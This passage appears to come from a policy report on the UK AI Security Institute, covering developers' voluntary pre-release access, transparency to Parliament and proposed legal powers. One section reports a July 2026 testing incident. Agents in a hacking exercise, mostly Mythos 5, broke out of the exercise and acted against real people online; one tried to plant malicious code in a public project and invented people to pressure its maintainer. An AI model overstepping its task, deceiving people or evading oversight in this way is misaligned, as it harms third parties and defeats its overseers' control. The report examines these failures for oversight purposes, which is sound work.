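Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help write the requirements for firms that test AI for government, especially for critical infrastructure such as power and water. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that checks whether testing organisations are competent, could then certify the firms that met them. This would partly answer the complaint that AISI examines models and neglects the systems in which people use them, because it would help other testers examine many more of those systems than AISI could itself. They acknowledge that this would also take AISI beyond its present remit, so ministers would have to widen it.

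Another proposal is for AISI to choose one or two neglected research problems and work on them with ARIA, the research funder. One candidate is verification, which means finding reliable ways to check claims about how a developer built and tested a system. Another is how to identify an AI agent and trace what it has done, so that a company can find out whose agent entered its network. The proposal's proponents believe other countries would trust the results because AISI belongs to neither the United States nor China, the two AI superpowers.

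That trust would be useful in any international agreement on AI, since governments will want to check one another's promises. But Britain's closeness to Washington may make Chinese officials doubt that AISI is neutral, especially since its best access comes from American companies.

Assurance and research would both compete with model testing for the same scientists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri regard technical staff as the institute's most important asset, and warn against spreading them too thinly. They do not want it to become a research funder or to lead the introduction of AI in public services. They think running fewer tests before release would free staff for the new work. But the institute owes its reputation, and much of what it could teach other testers, to examining models that hardly anyone else has seen.

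## Does voluntary access hold? The record from 2023 to 2026

Since the summer of 2024 the institute has usually been able to test the leading American models before release. It has also received at least one late and run short of time with others, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of the biggest developers to stop sharing new models with it for the time being. Journalists and MPs tend to describe all of this as AISI being refused access, but the causes differ, and so do the remedies:

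- In a refusal, a developer could share a model and chooses not to. Bad publicity might change its mind, and so might a law.
- In a delay, the developer shares the model only after people have started using it, when a fault is harder to correct.
- With shallow access, AISI gets the model in time but has too few days with it, or sees a version that differs from the one the developer releases.
- In a veto, a foreign government stops a developer from sharing. Putting pressure on the company then achieves little, because the decision is no longer the company's.

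These are the main cases that journalists, MPs or the companies themselves have made public:

| When | Developer and model | What happened | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic | No testing before release, according to Politico | Refusal or delay |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | AISI received it after its experimental release | Delay |
| By July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | AISI could not verify the final configuration | Shallow access |
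| June 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | AISI had only interim results because time was short | Shallow access |
| 12–30 June 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | A US export order barred foreigners from using them | Veto |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic released it without giving it to AISI | Refusal or veto |
| September–October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, new models | The White House wanted to review them first | Veto |

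No developer in these cases publicly said it could have shared a finished model with AISI but preferred not to. Meta came closest to saying this in 2024.

### A slow start

Ministers had wanted the institute's tests to be ready for the models due in 2024. That February, the Financial Times reported that leading companies were pressing the government for more detail about the tests, including how long they would take and what would happen to the results. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let AISI test a model before release. It named OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, which had released its Claude 3 models in March. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to early access.

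Politico's sources were largely unnamed, but some of the companies responded on the record. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea but very difficult to carry out, and said the company was working with AISI on how to do it. Nick Clegg, a former Deputy Prime Minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies should not have to jump through hoops in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American AI safety institute. Google DeepMind said AISI had access to some of its most capable models for research and safety work, but did not say how early AISI had received them.

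Jack Clark described a real practical problem. The institute was about five months old, and nobody had much experience deciding how long a government should have with an unreleased model, which version it should see, or how to keep it from leaking. Clegg's objection was closer to a refusal, because more experience at AISI would not have answered it. A company that thinks tests by one government are enough will naturally choose tests by its own government.

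As others repeated the story, they stated it with more certainty. The SIT Committee had called the reported difficulties a concern "if accurate". Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reported without that qualification that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models. Greg Clark, who then chaired the committee, said the Bletchley summit had resulted in "an agreement that developers would submit new models". The published Bletchley statement contains no such promise, and the evidence that developers were withholding models still came mainly from Politico.

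### Early access becomes normal

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, eight weeks after Politico's report, and announced that AISI had tested it beforehand and shared its results with the American institute. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of the same model, and then OpenAI's o1, before release, and published a report on each. Anthropic had evidently been working out how to cooperate, as it claimed.

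In October 2025 an MP asked whether the government would assess the effect of making pre-deployment testing compulsory. Narayan replied, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that AISI evaluated models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers".

More powerful models followed. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 3 before its launch in November 2025, Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI supplied GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. Some of these models had abilities that had alarmed governments, and companies might have been expected to guard those most closely. No British law required companies to supply any of them, so these successes are evidence for the voluntary system. They also show that a developer's record can improve quickly, so a single bad month is not enough to conclude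 that access is over.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind had been the most cooperative developer in Politico's account, but a year later it was responsible for the best-documented delay. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a first safety document about three weeks later.

On 29 August, 60 MPs and peers from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking promises made at the Seoul AI summit. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and the signatories included the online safety campaigner Baroness Kidron and Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary. Google told Time magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI, but only after releasing the model in March. It said it was honouring its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI.

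March is the better date to treat as the release, although Google could argue for June, when it declared the model generally available. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model could do so as soon as it was open to the public, whatever the company called the release. Accepting June would also let developers avoid early testing by calling a release experimental, which would leave the words "before deployment" with very little meaning.

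The accusation that Google broke its Seoul commitments is harder to sustain in full. Companies there agreed to assess the risks of their models before deployment and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part. They did not agree to share models with AISI by any particular date. The parliamentarians therefore had a better case against Google for publishing its safety information late than for sharing the model late.

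Google shared its next major model, Gemini 3, with the institute in time. The letter may have encouraged Google to share it earlier, but the company has not said so.

### Too little time, or the wrong version

A developer that gives AISI shallow access can still truthfully announce that the institute tested its model. Outsiders usually learn that the access was shallow only if somebody reads the developer's safety documents closely. The cases that Charlie Maynard MP raised with Narayan in July 2026 had different causes.

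AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5, which matters because safeguards often change during testing. If testers find a way past a safeguard and the developer repairs it, AISI cannot know whether the repair works until someone attacks the new version. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the difficulty was time. Developers work to launch dates, so a late start leaves less time for testing.

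Problems like these go back to the first joint tests. In their December 2024 report on o1, the British and American institutes noted that the version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Trouble using tools makes a model look less capable than it is, so testing an unfinished version can give false reassurance.

Limited testing time will probably become a bigger problem as models take on longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attack on the Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours, nearly half of the four days AISI spent in November testing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, before release. Testers can run many attempts at once, but they can't easily study the results of one attempt, change the test and start again. They could learn more from a few days with a model in 2024, when most tasks that models could complete were short.

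OpenAI allowed AISI to do a great deal in those four days, including testing the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. Access can therefore be deep but brief, and readers learn little about its depth or length from a statement that AISI "had access".

### The American export order of June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, arguments about access were mostly about what companies would agree to. On 12 June the American government intervened directly, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice under export law that a specific company needs a licence to export a particular product. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, wherever that person was and even if they worked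 for Anthropic.

The department was concerned that people could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic complied but played the problem down, calling it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). The company also suspended both models for everyone. Westminster Brief recorded a peer telling the Lords on 16 June that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

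AISI had already examined Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release, so the order did not deprive it of early access. But the terms covered foreign nationals generally, with no exemption for Britain despite its close security relationship with the United States. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the terms even excluded people defending the computer networks of America's international partners. Anthropic would also have needed a licence before most of AISI's scientists could do further work on the models.

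The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the American government more early access. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 went only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

Meanwhile, the White House had begun making informal requests. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 initially to a few government-approved partners. Axios described it as the first time the American government had asked a company to limit a model before its launch. By mid-July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets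 access* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

These requests, which were not aimed at AISI, showed that Washington expected to decide who saw the most powerful American models first and that companies would generally go along with it. AISI's access now depended on the consent of both the companies and the US government, although it had agreements only with the companies.

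### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, though it had given access to similar American organisations. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) repeated the newspaper's account of concern in Whitehall and at the institute. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

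This appears to be the first time Anthropic has bypassed the institute since the company began sharing models with AISI in mid-2024. Several outlets called it the first time ever, which is wrong if Politico was right in 2024 that AISI did not test the Claude 3 models before release either. Going back on the practice of sharing models is arguably more serious than having been slow to start it.

Anthropic did not explain its decision to ITPro. The best public clue is the company's launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organisations", and that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". If Anthropic had simply lost interest in AISI, it would have had no need to mention the American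 government. The wording suggests that Washington had some say in the matter, but Anthropic did not say in the announcement that Washington had forbidden anything.

The Cabinet Office did not complain in public. Its spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only the previous week. Ministers had good reason to be tactful if they were trying to recover access in private, but the spokesperson did not address why Anthropic had withheld the model.

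The loss was larger than the limited release of Mythos 5.1 suggests. Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the launch, that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 was open to general use, with extra protections that blocked certain tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cyber security. AISI could study Fable 5.1 once it was public, as anyone could. But testing how dangerous a model would be if somebody defeated its protections requires a version that will attempt those tasks. Mythos 5.1 came closer to that, and according to Anthropic it had the strongest cyber abilities of any model the company had released.

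Anthropic said that an outside evaluator, METR, had tested the model and that its findings were consistent with the company's view that the model posed a low risk of speeding up AI research. AISI studies a wider range of dangers. At the same launch, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber tests. AISI therefore missed a more capable model when its developer had become less confident about that risk.

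The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collects reactions from people who fitted the case to opinions they already held. Ed Newton-Rex, a creators' rights campaigner, said an institute that relied on voluntary access had "no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed British rules on online speech, though neither Anthropic nor the White House has given those rules as a reason. The Next Web suggested, more usefully, that the next launch would show whether this was a single decision or a policy.

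Like Britain, the European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, had to wait. It negotiated for months over access to Mythos after Anthropic made an offer in late May. When ENISA began testing, it received Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine. ENISA wanted the model for defensive work, not for testing before release, so the cases are not identical. Still, ENISA also had to do without the newest version, which makes a specific quarrel between Anthropic and AISI less likely.

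### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had approached OpenAI in June. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, so it is better established than many stories about access. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

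This was a request rather than an export order, and no published document sets out its terms. Politico wrote that the White House had "asked" companies to stop sharing, though some later accounts said "ordered". The difference probably mattered little to the companies. Anthropic had seen in June how quickly the administration could turn a concern into a legal ban, and both companies needed the administration's goodwill for future releases.

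A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The first was security, as the White House wanted to be sure that American systems were protected before developers shared the models with partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported this, using Reuters' account. The second was "because they're American companies", which the official said had been the policy for every new frontier model.

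The security argument makes some sense. A model that is very good at finding software weaknesses gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government will want to fix its own systems before more people can search for those weaknesses. But the argument applies poorly to AISI, which belongs to a close ally, works with British intelligence, and had handled several unreleased models without any publicly known leak. Its testing also benefits Americans, who use the same models. One commentator quoted by The Next Web thought AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If so, withholding models from AISI meant fewer skilled people looked for faults before Americans started using them.

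The second reason is about priority more than safety. It recalls Clegg's position in 2024, when his company said its main relationship was with the American institute. In 2026 the American government insisted on something similar on the companies' behalf.

The White House wanted AISI to wait until American officials had finished reviewing a model, which could easily have ruled out pre-release testing by AISI altogether. AISI could still do useful work if the American review ended a month before launch. But if it ended on the eve of launch, AISI would receive the model at the same time as the public unless the company postponed the release, which competition makes companies reluctant to do. The published accounts do not mention a deadline for the American review.

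The official's claim that this had always been the policy is hard to reconcile with events. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier, and Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. The claim could still be true if American testers had finished first each time. Otherwise, either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the administration had not enforced it consistently.

It is also unclear which models the request affected. Kelly connected it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. If Kelly is right, Anthropic had withheld two models from AISI in a month. But these three models were already public when Politico's story appeared, and Stan's account names only Mythos 5.1 as one AISI had not received. De Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. There is therefore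 good evidence only that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1, though it may also have lacked access to the other three.

Stan reports that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the White House's request so far, citing its failure to share Mythos 5.1. If the White House had made its wishes known by 1 September, the supposed refusal was really a veto, or at least Anthropic's guess at what would please the government. If the request came later, Anthropic made the first decision itself. The announcement on 1 September and the official's remark about a standing policy both suggest a veto, but the question remains open because nobody has published the date of the request. If it was a veto, naming Anthropic as a company that refused access might have embarrassed it for following its own government's instructions.

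### The reversal

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. According to Reuters' summary, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters. Later that month, Narayan confirmed in a statement to MPs that the government had spent weeks talking to developers and the American government to keep its access.

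Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays The Telegraph's explanation that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes. That is plausible, and Burnham had also met Trump in New York on 22 September, two days before the request became public. But British ministers had an obvious interest in taking credit, and the administration may have become more interested in safety testing for its own reasons. Two days before The Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

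Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access was restored after 17 days. That figure matches the time between the reports in Politico and The Telegraph, so it measures how long the public knew about the problem, and the request may have been in force before the first report. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the disruption lasted 40 days, or longer for that model if Anthropic did not share it as soon as the request ended.

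The reports do not establish whether AISI now receives models at the same time as American testers or after them, or whether the administration promised not to repeat its request. In June, one signed letter had imposed the export controls and another had removed them. No similar public document records the September request, which made it easy to drop and would make it just as easy to revive. A British law might not have overcome the request, since OpenAI and Anthropic would still have had to answer to Washington.

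Butcher includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could see again, although earlier reports of the request mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company, so the White House could probably have pressured it through its parent, though there is no good evidence that this happened.

Early access has resumed at least in part. AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October and had access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, days before OpenAI released it. Published accounts establish that Anthropic was free to share its models again, but not that it did.

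The voluntary system therefore recovered fairly quickly from its worst test so far. It recovered because ministers persuaded a foreign government, or because that government changed its mind, not because AISI's arrangements with the companies protected it. After September, it is hard to dispute the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's point that voluntary access does not guarantee early testing, even if it is still the best Britain can get.

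### What press reports miss

A history based on news stories will exaggerate some problems and miss others. Journalists report when a powerful model fails to reach AISI, but seldom when one arrives on time. The government adds to this imbalance by declining to comment on individual models. We can't calculate a failure rate from the seven cases in the table because the number of models AISI asked for isn't public.

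Delays and shallow access are probably more common than the list suggests. Google disclosed that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro late only after 60 parliamentarians had complained about a slightly different issue. Maynard found his examples in July because he was questioning a minister on the subject. A developer that gave AISI three days when its scientists had asked for three weeks would have no reason to announce it, and scientists who wanted access to the next model would be wise not to mention it either.

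The news coverage also concentrates on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When Narayan told MPs in July that AISI had evaluated all the recent core models, he was referring to those three companies' models. Meta and xAI both took part in the Bletchley agreement on testing, but a ministerial answer from January, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, does not make clear whether either had given AISI early access to its latest models. Chinese developers took no part in the agreement, so when one releases a powerful open-weight model without showing it to AISI first, there is no broken commitment to report. The institute can download and test such a model on the day of release, but by then it is available to everyone else too.

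People who speak to journalists have their own reasons for doing so. Officials worried about American protectionism talked to the Financial Times about the lack of access to Mythos 5.1, and a British official confirmed the White House request while ministers were trying to reverse it. Their accounts may well be accurate, but a minister who wanted to avoid offending a company or an ally could have kept a similar problem out of the newspapers, especially if it lasted only a week or two.

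All these reports concern models that companies were about to release. Developers also use powerful models internally, sometimes for months, and may never release them, so a record of launches leaves out models that companies are using to build the next ones.

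## Can Parliament and the public check its work?

Outsiders can check a good deal of what the institute finds about some models, but very little about how it deals with developers. AISI now publishes detailed results under the models' real names, and it gave a frank account of a serious failure in its own testing in July 2026. But ministers will not normally say which models it has tested, how long it had them or what the developers changed afterwards. MPs have to piece this together from newspapers and company documents.

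### What an outsider can find out

In its February 2024 paper on evaluations, the AI Safety Institute said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would also keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. The institute did not set a deadline for publishing or explain who would choose the results.

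Someone trying to follow a test from start to finish would have several questions:

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which models did AISI test, and when? | A total of more than 30 by October 2025, and the names that AISI, ministers or developers have chosen to disclose |
| What access did it have? | Dates, versions and safeguard settings for some tests |
| What did it find? | Detailed results for some models, especially on cyber-attacks, and trends across many |
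| What did the developer change? | General assurances from ministers, and whatever the developer announces |
| What did AISI leave out? | Broad categories of sensitive information |
| Who decided to leave it out? | Nothing in the 2024 policy |

AISI has become much more open about its findings. Its first results, in May 2024, identified five models only by colour. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers could not tell whose models they were, or whether AISI had received the developers' latest versions. AISI later gave the number of models as four, and without names, outsiders could not easily work out why.

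By the end of that year it was naming models in its joint reports with the American institute. In 2026 the AI Security Institute published a separate evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyber abilities. Its December report on the Zero Energy network gave the number of runs and the time and cost of each success, and disclosed a mistake in the institute's own setup. That is enough detail for an independent security specialist to challenge the findings. The old complaint that AISI hides its findings behind colour labels for models is therefore out of date, at least for the tests it chooses to write up.

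It is much harder to learn about the tests AISI does not write up, which may have been dull or may have embarrassed a company. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report helps a little because it draws on results from many models, but trends don't show whether a particular developer fixed a particular fault. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* calls AISI's work "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. It also says the findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but the public can't see most of those decisions.

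### "No running commentary"

When asked about individual models, ministers say they give no running commentary, as Narayan did in January 2026. According to Parallel Parliament, he cited "commercial and security sensitivities" but said AISI aimed to publish results where possible. Later that month an MP asked whether the institute had assessed Grok, xAI's chatbot, for harms before its launch. Narayan (2026) replied in *Grok* that AISI regularly tested models from leading companies and worked with them to improve safeguards, but that the government would not say which ones.

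A further question in February was only about what information the department held on an assessment of Grok. Narayan's second *Grok* answer (2026) was much the same.

These answers don't tell MPs whether AISI tested Grok. AISI had said in 2024 that it could not evaluate every model and chose among them by estimated risk, so it may never have asked for access to Grok. It may have asked and been refused by xAI, or it may have tested the model and found problems that xAI then fixed or ignored. Parliament might want to give AISI more money if it never asked, or legal powers if xAI refused, but it has no way to tell which happened.

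Ministers do not apply the rule consistently either, and two of the government's disclosures made the institute look good. In June a minister told the Lords that AISI had received Mythos and Fable before their release, as Westminster Brief recorded. In September a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra early, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

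There may be an innocent explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety documents that mention outside testing, so ministers may have thought there was nothing confidential left to protect, while xAI may not have agreed to any disclosure. In that case, Narayan could have told the MP that the developer had not consented. That answer would have revealed nothing about the model, and MPs would have known whom to ask next.

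A freedom of information request is a better tool for the second Grok question because it places duties on a department that a minister answering an MP does not have. The department must normally confirm whether it holds the information, even if it refuses to release it, though it can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny this. When it withholds information, it must name the exemption it relies on. If it claims that disclosure would harm commercial interests or national security, it must usually weigh that harm against the public interest in knowing.

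### The dispute with the business committee

Narayan appeared on 8 July 2026 as part of the final panel in the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry on AI and the workforce. That month the committee also asked to meet AISI, but it received no definite reply for nearly two months.

In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, written on 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. AISI had finally replied to the committee's staff but had offered a meeting date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne said the meeting was "central" to the evidence the committee needed to finish its inquiry, and that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a date in a sitting week and an answer by 15 September, and sent a copy to Narayan.

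Ministers moved AISI to a new department in July, and at the end of the month it discovered the failure in its own tests. Either event could have made a meeting hard to arrange, but neither explains why it took so long to confirm the request. AISI had already published its account of what went wrong by 7 September, so the delay looks more like a failure to treat the committee as a priority than an attempt to hide something.

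De Zoete appeared in public on 13 October, about three months after the committee's request. He appeared alongside Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones, the director general for science, innovation and growth in the business department, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. They followed the former employees and the companies, so MPs could ask them about both accounts. Byrne had wanted the session in order to finish an earlier inquiry, but by then the committee was opening a new one into AI safety, and the session began that inquiry instead.

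The main concession the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported was about policy. Byrne said the next day that senior officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". He did not name the officials, and he was arguing for new rules, so he may have put it more sharply than they did. But his account is consistent with what the minister, Narayan, had told him in September, that every option was still under consideration.

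In its summary of the session, the committee did not mention AISI's unpublished results or the slow reply to its request. It put a recording online and promised a transcript. It also said it would keep the inquiry open, track the government's commitments and return to questions that witnesses had not answered. This follow-up is a better way to scrutinise a body like AISI than a single hearing, because MPs can learn how the institute makes decisions by questioning its director for an afternoon, but they can't check a test result that way.

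### The failure in the institute's own tests

AISI was more open about its own mistake than ministers usually are about the institute's routine work. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The agents' task was to break into a simulated computer network. Staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models to compare an existing version with a new one. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise, taking 19 unauthorised actions in total.

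Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were careful.

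The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, to see what the models could do at their most capable. It listed several faults of its own:

- It had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.
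- It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and found the problem through general security checks.
- Mistakes in the setup of some runs led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task without breaking out of it.
- It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet.

AISI attributed only some of the agents' behaviour to these faults. Some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI was also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

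The institute warned GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing, and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. On 23 October it published a further analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which looked at why Mythos 5 had ignored the limits of its task. By then it had described its security changes separately, and Anthropic had done its own analysis of the model.

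This is a good record of disclosure. AISI gave numbers, named the models and admitted mistakes that outsiders would probably never have found. But it investigated itself and chose which evidence to publish, so the METR review matters. In the same report, AISI called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and admitted that it had no live monitoring of agents with open internet access.

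The report also weakens the case for secrecy elsewhere. AISI disclosed that it had tested Mythos 5 in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, with the safeguards off, although the results embarrassed both companies. An MP had asked for much less information than this about Grok, and ministers refused to give it. Neither case involved a secret product. Grok was public when the MP asked about it, and the other two models were already in use, at least by selected customers, when AISI disclosed its tests.

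Narayan told Parliament about the incident in a written statement on 7 September, the day of Byrne's complaint and six weeks after the discovery. A written statement, unlike one made in the chamber, does not let MPs question the minister immediately. He said that AISI had stopped the activity and published the results of its investigation, and that it was now restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and isolating its agents better, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre.

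The statement was accurate but did not give MPs a clear picture of what had happened at AISI. Narayan covered incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the same passage and mostly described the agents' behaviour collectively. He attributed the open internet access to AISI but did not say how many unauthorised actions there were or which models took them. He also said that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". This means the government's own testers fell short of the practice the government recommends, though Narayan did not say so directly.

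### What the auditors have examined

Neither the National Audit Office nor the Public Accounts Committee appears to have published an audit of AISI. Both have reported instead on how public bodies use AI in their own work. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) surveyed 87 public bodies and found that 37% had put AI to use. It expressly left out the regulation of AI in the wider economy. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025) has chapters on matters such as old computer systems, staff skills and procurement.

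The National Audit Office could audit AISI's work even where that work is secret. It already audits the intelligence agencies' accounts, and its legal right to see departments' papers would cover AISI's unpublished results. It can leave sensitive details out of what it publishes.

In 2024 the auditors criticised the government's draft strategy for AI in public services because it had no clear owner, no funding plan and no measures of performance. They could ask about the same things at AISI, which has changed departments since. To decide whether the institute gives value for money, they would have to find out:

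- what it spends on testing each model, including staff and computing power, and whether it keeps the specialists it recruits;
- how many of the models it asked for arrived before release, and how long it had with each;
- how many serious faults it found that the developer had missed, and how many of those the developer repaired;
- what ministers, regulators or the National Cyber Security Centre did differently because of its results.

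AISI should already have most of the figures on cost and access. The faults are harder to assess, because only the developer knows what its own testers had already found, and the auditors have no general right to search a company's files. The auditors could still compare the reports AISI sent to each developer with the safety documents the company published later. If a company announced a repair soon after AISI reported the weakness, that would not prove that AISI was responsible, but it would be better evidence than anything now public.

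Simple totals would mislead, because AISI could raise the number of models it tests by choosing minor ones. The auditors would learn more by following a few important tests in detail, from the request for the model to the decision it influenced. They could then judge whether testing shortly before a release is a good use of scarce scientists.

### Which secrets need keeping

AISI has good reasons to keep some of its work secret. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name, explains that staff handle information about how people could misuse a model or remove its safeguards. AISI would help attackers if it published a working method for getting past a safeguard, or a finding that would help someone make a weapon. Some of this information is so sensitive that AISI was still working out at the time how to share findings related to national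 security even with the developers.

AISI could usually publish the name of a model, the date of a test and the number of serious faults safely, because the danger lies in the technical detail. The exception is a fault that has not been fixed, since announcing that a public model has a serious weakness encourages people to look for it. AISI could reasonably wait for the fix before saying anything.

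AISI also has to keep its questions from developers, who could train a model on them, and it wants companies to guarantee that they will not record its tests. But it could publish the subjects it tests without revealing the questions. It already writes much of what outsiders would need, because it plans its experiments and outlines its report before it receives a model. If it released a summary of that plan after the model's launch, readers could see which tests it had intended to run and which it had dropped for lack of time or access.

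Commercial confidence is a strong reason for secrecy before a launch, when a leaked name or date could help a competitor. AISI gives each main company one code name and each pre-release test another, and it restricts information to named groups of staff who need it. After the launch this reason mostly disappears, because a competitor learns little from knowing that AISI received a model nine days before the public did. A developer could still fairly object to AISI describing a version the developer never released, or explaining exactly how a safeguard works.

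None of these reasons explains very well the secrecy about the facts most useful to Parliament, namely which companies refused access, allowed too little time for testing, or released a model against AISI's advice. The need to keep companies cooperating explains it better, although Narayan did not mention this in his answers about individual models. That need is a serious consideration because AISI wants versions of models without safeguards, regular discussions with the developers' own experts, and up to several weeks for its most thorough tests, and a company can refuse all of it. Developers might offer less if they expected every disagreement to be reported in the newspapers.

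But this kind of secrecy protects a relationship while hiding the evidence of whether that relationship is working. Ministers who say voluntary access succeeds are asking Parliament to trust them on a point they could document.

AISI could publish yearly totals, without naming developers, of the models it requested, those it received before release, and the serious faults that developers did or did not fix. Readers might guess some of the names because there are so few leading developers, but a guess would do less damage than an accusation from a minister. Ministers could let a small group of MPs and peers see what AISI withholds, including the names, in private. This group could be the Intelligence and Security Committee, which already reads secret material from the intelligence agencies, or a few members of the business committee. The public would still have to rely on the group's judgement,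 but neither AISI nor the developers would have chosen its members.

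## Would legal powers make the institute stronger or weaker?

A British law could probably get AISI more time with a model that its developer wants to sell in Britain. It could do much less if the model is on a server in California and the American government does not want Britain to have it. Both problems arose in 2026, so people who agree that the institute should see more models can still disagree about whether a law would help.

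### How the promised law faded

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies building the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, included a similar commitment. By October 2026 ministers had introduced no such law, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given them a power to make regulations on AI safety, but they had not used it. That power mainly concerns illegal AI-generated content, so it would be a weak legal basis for making a company hand over a frontier model.

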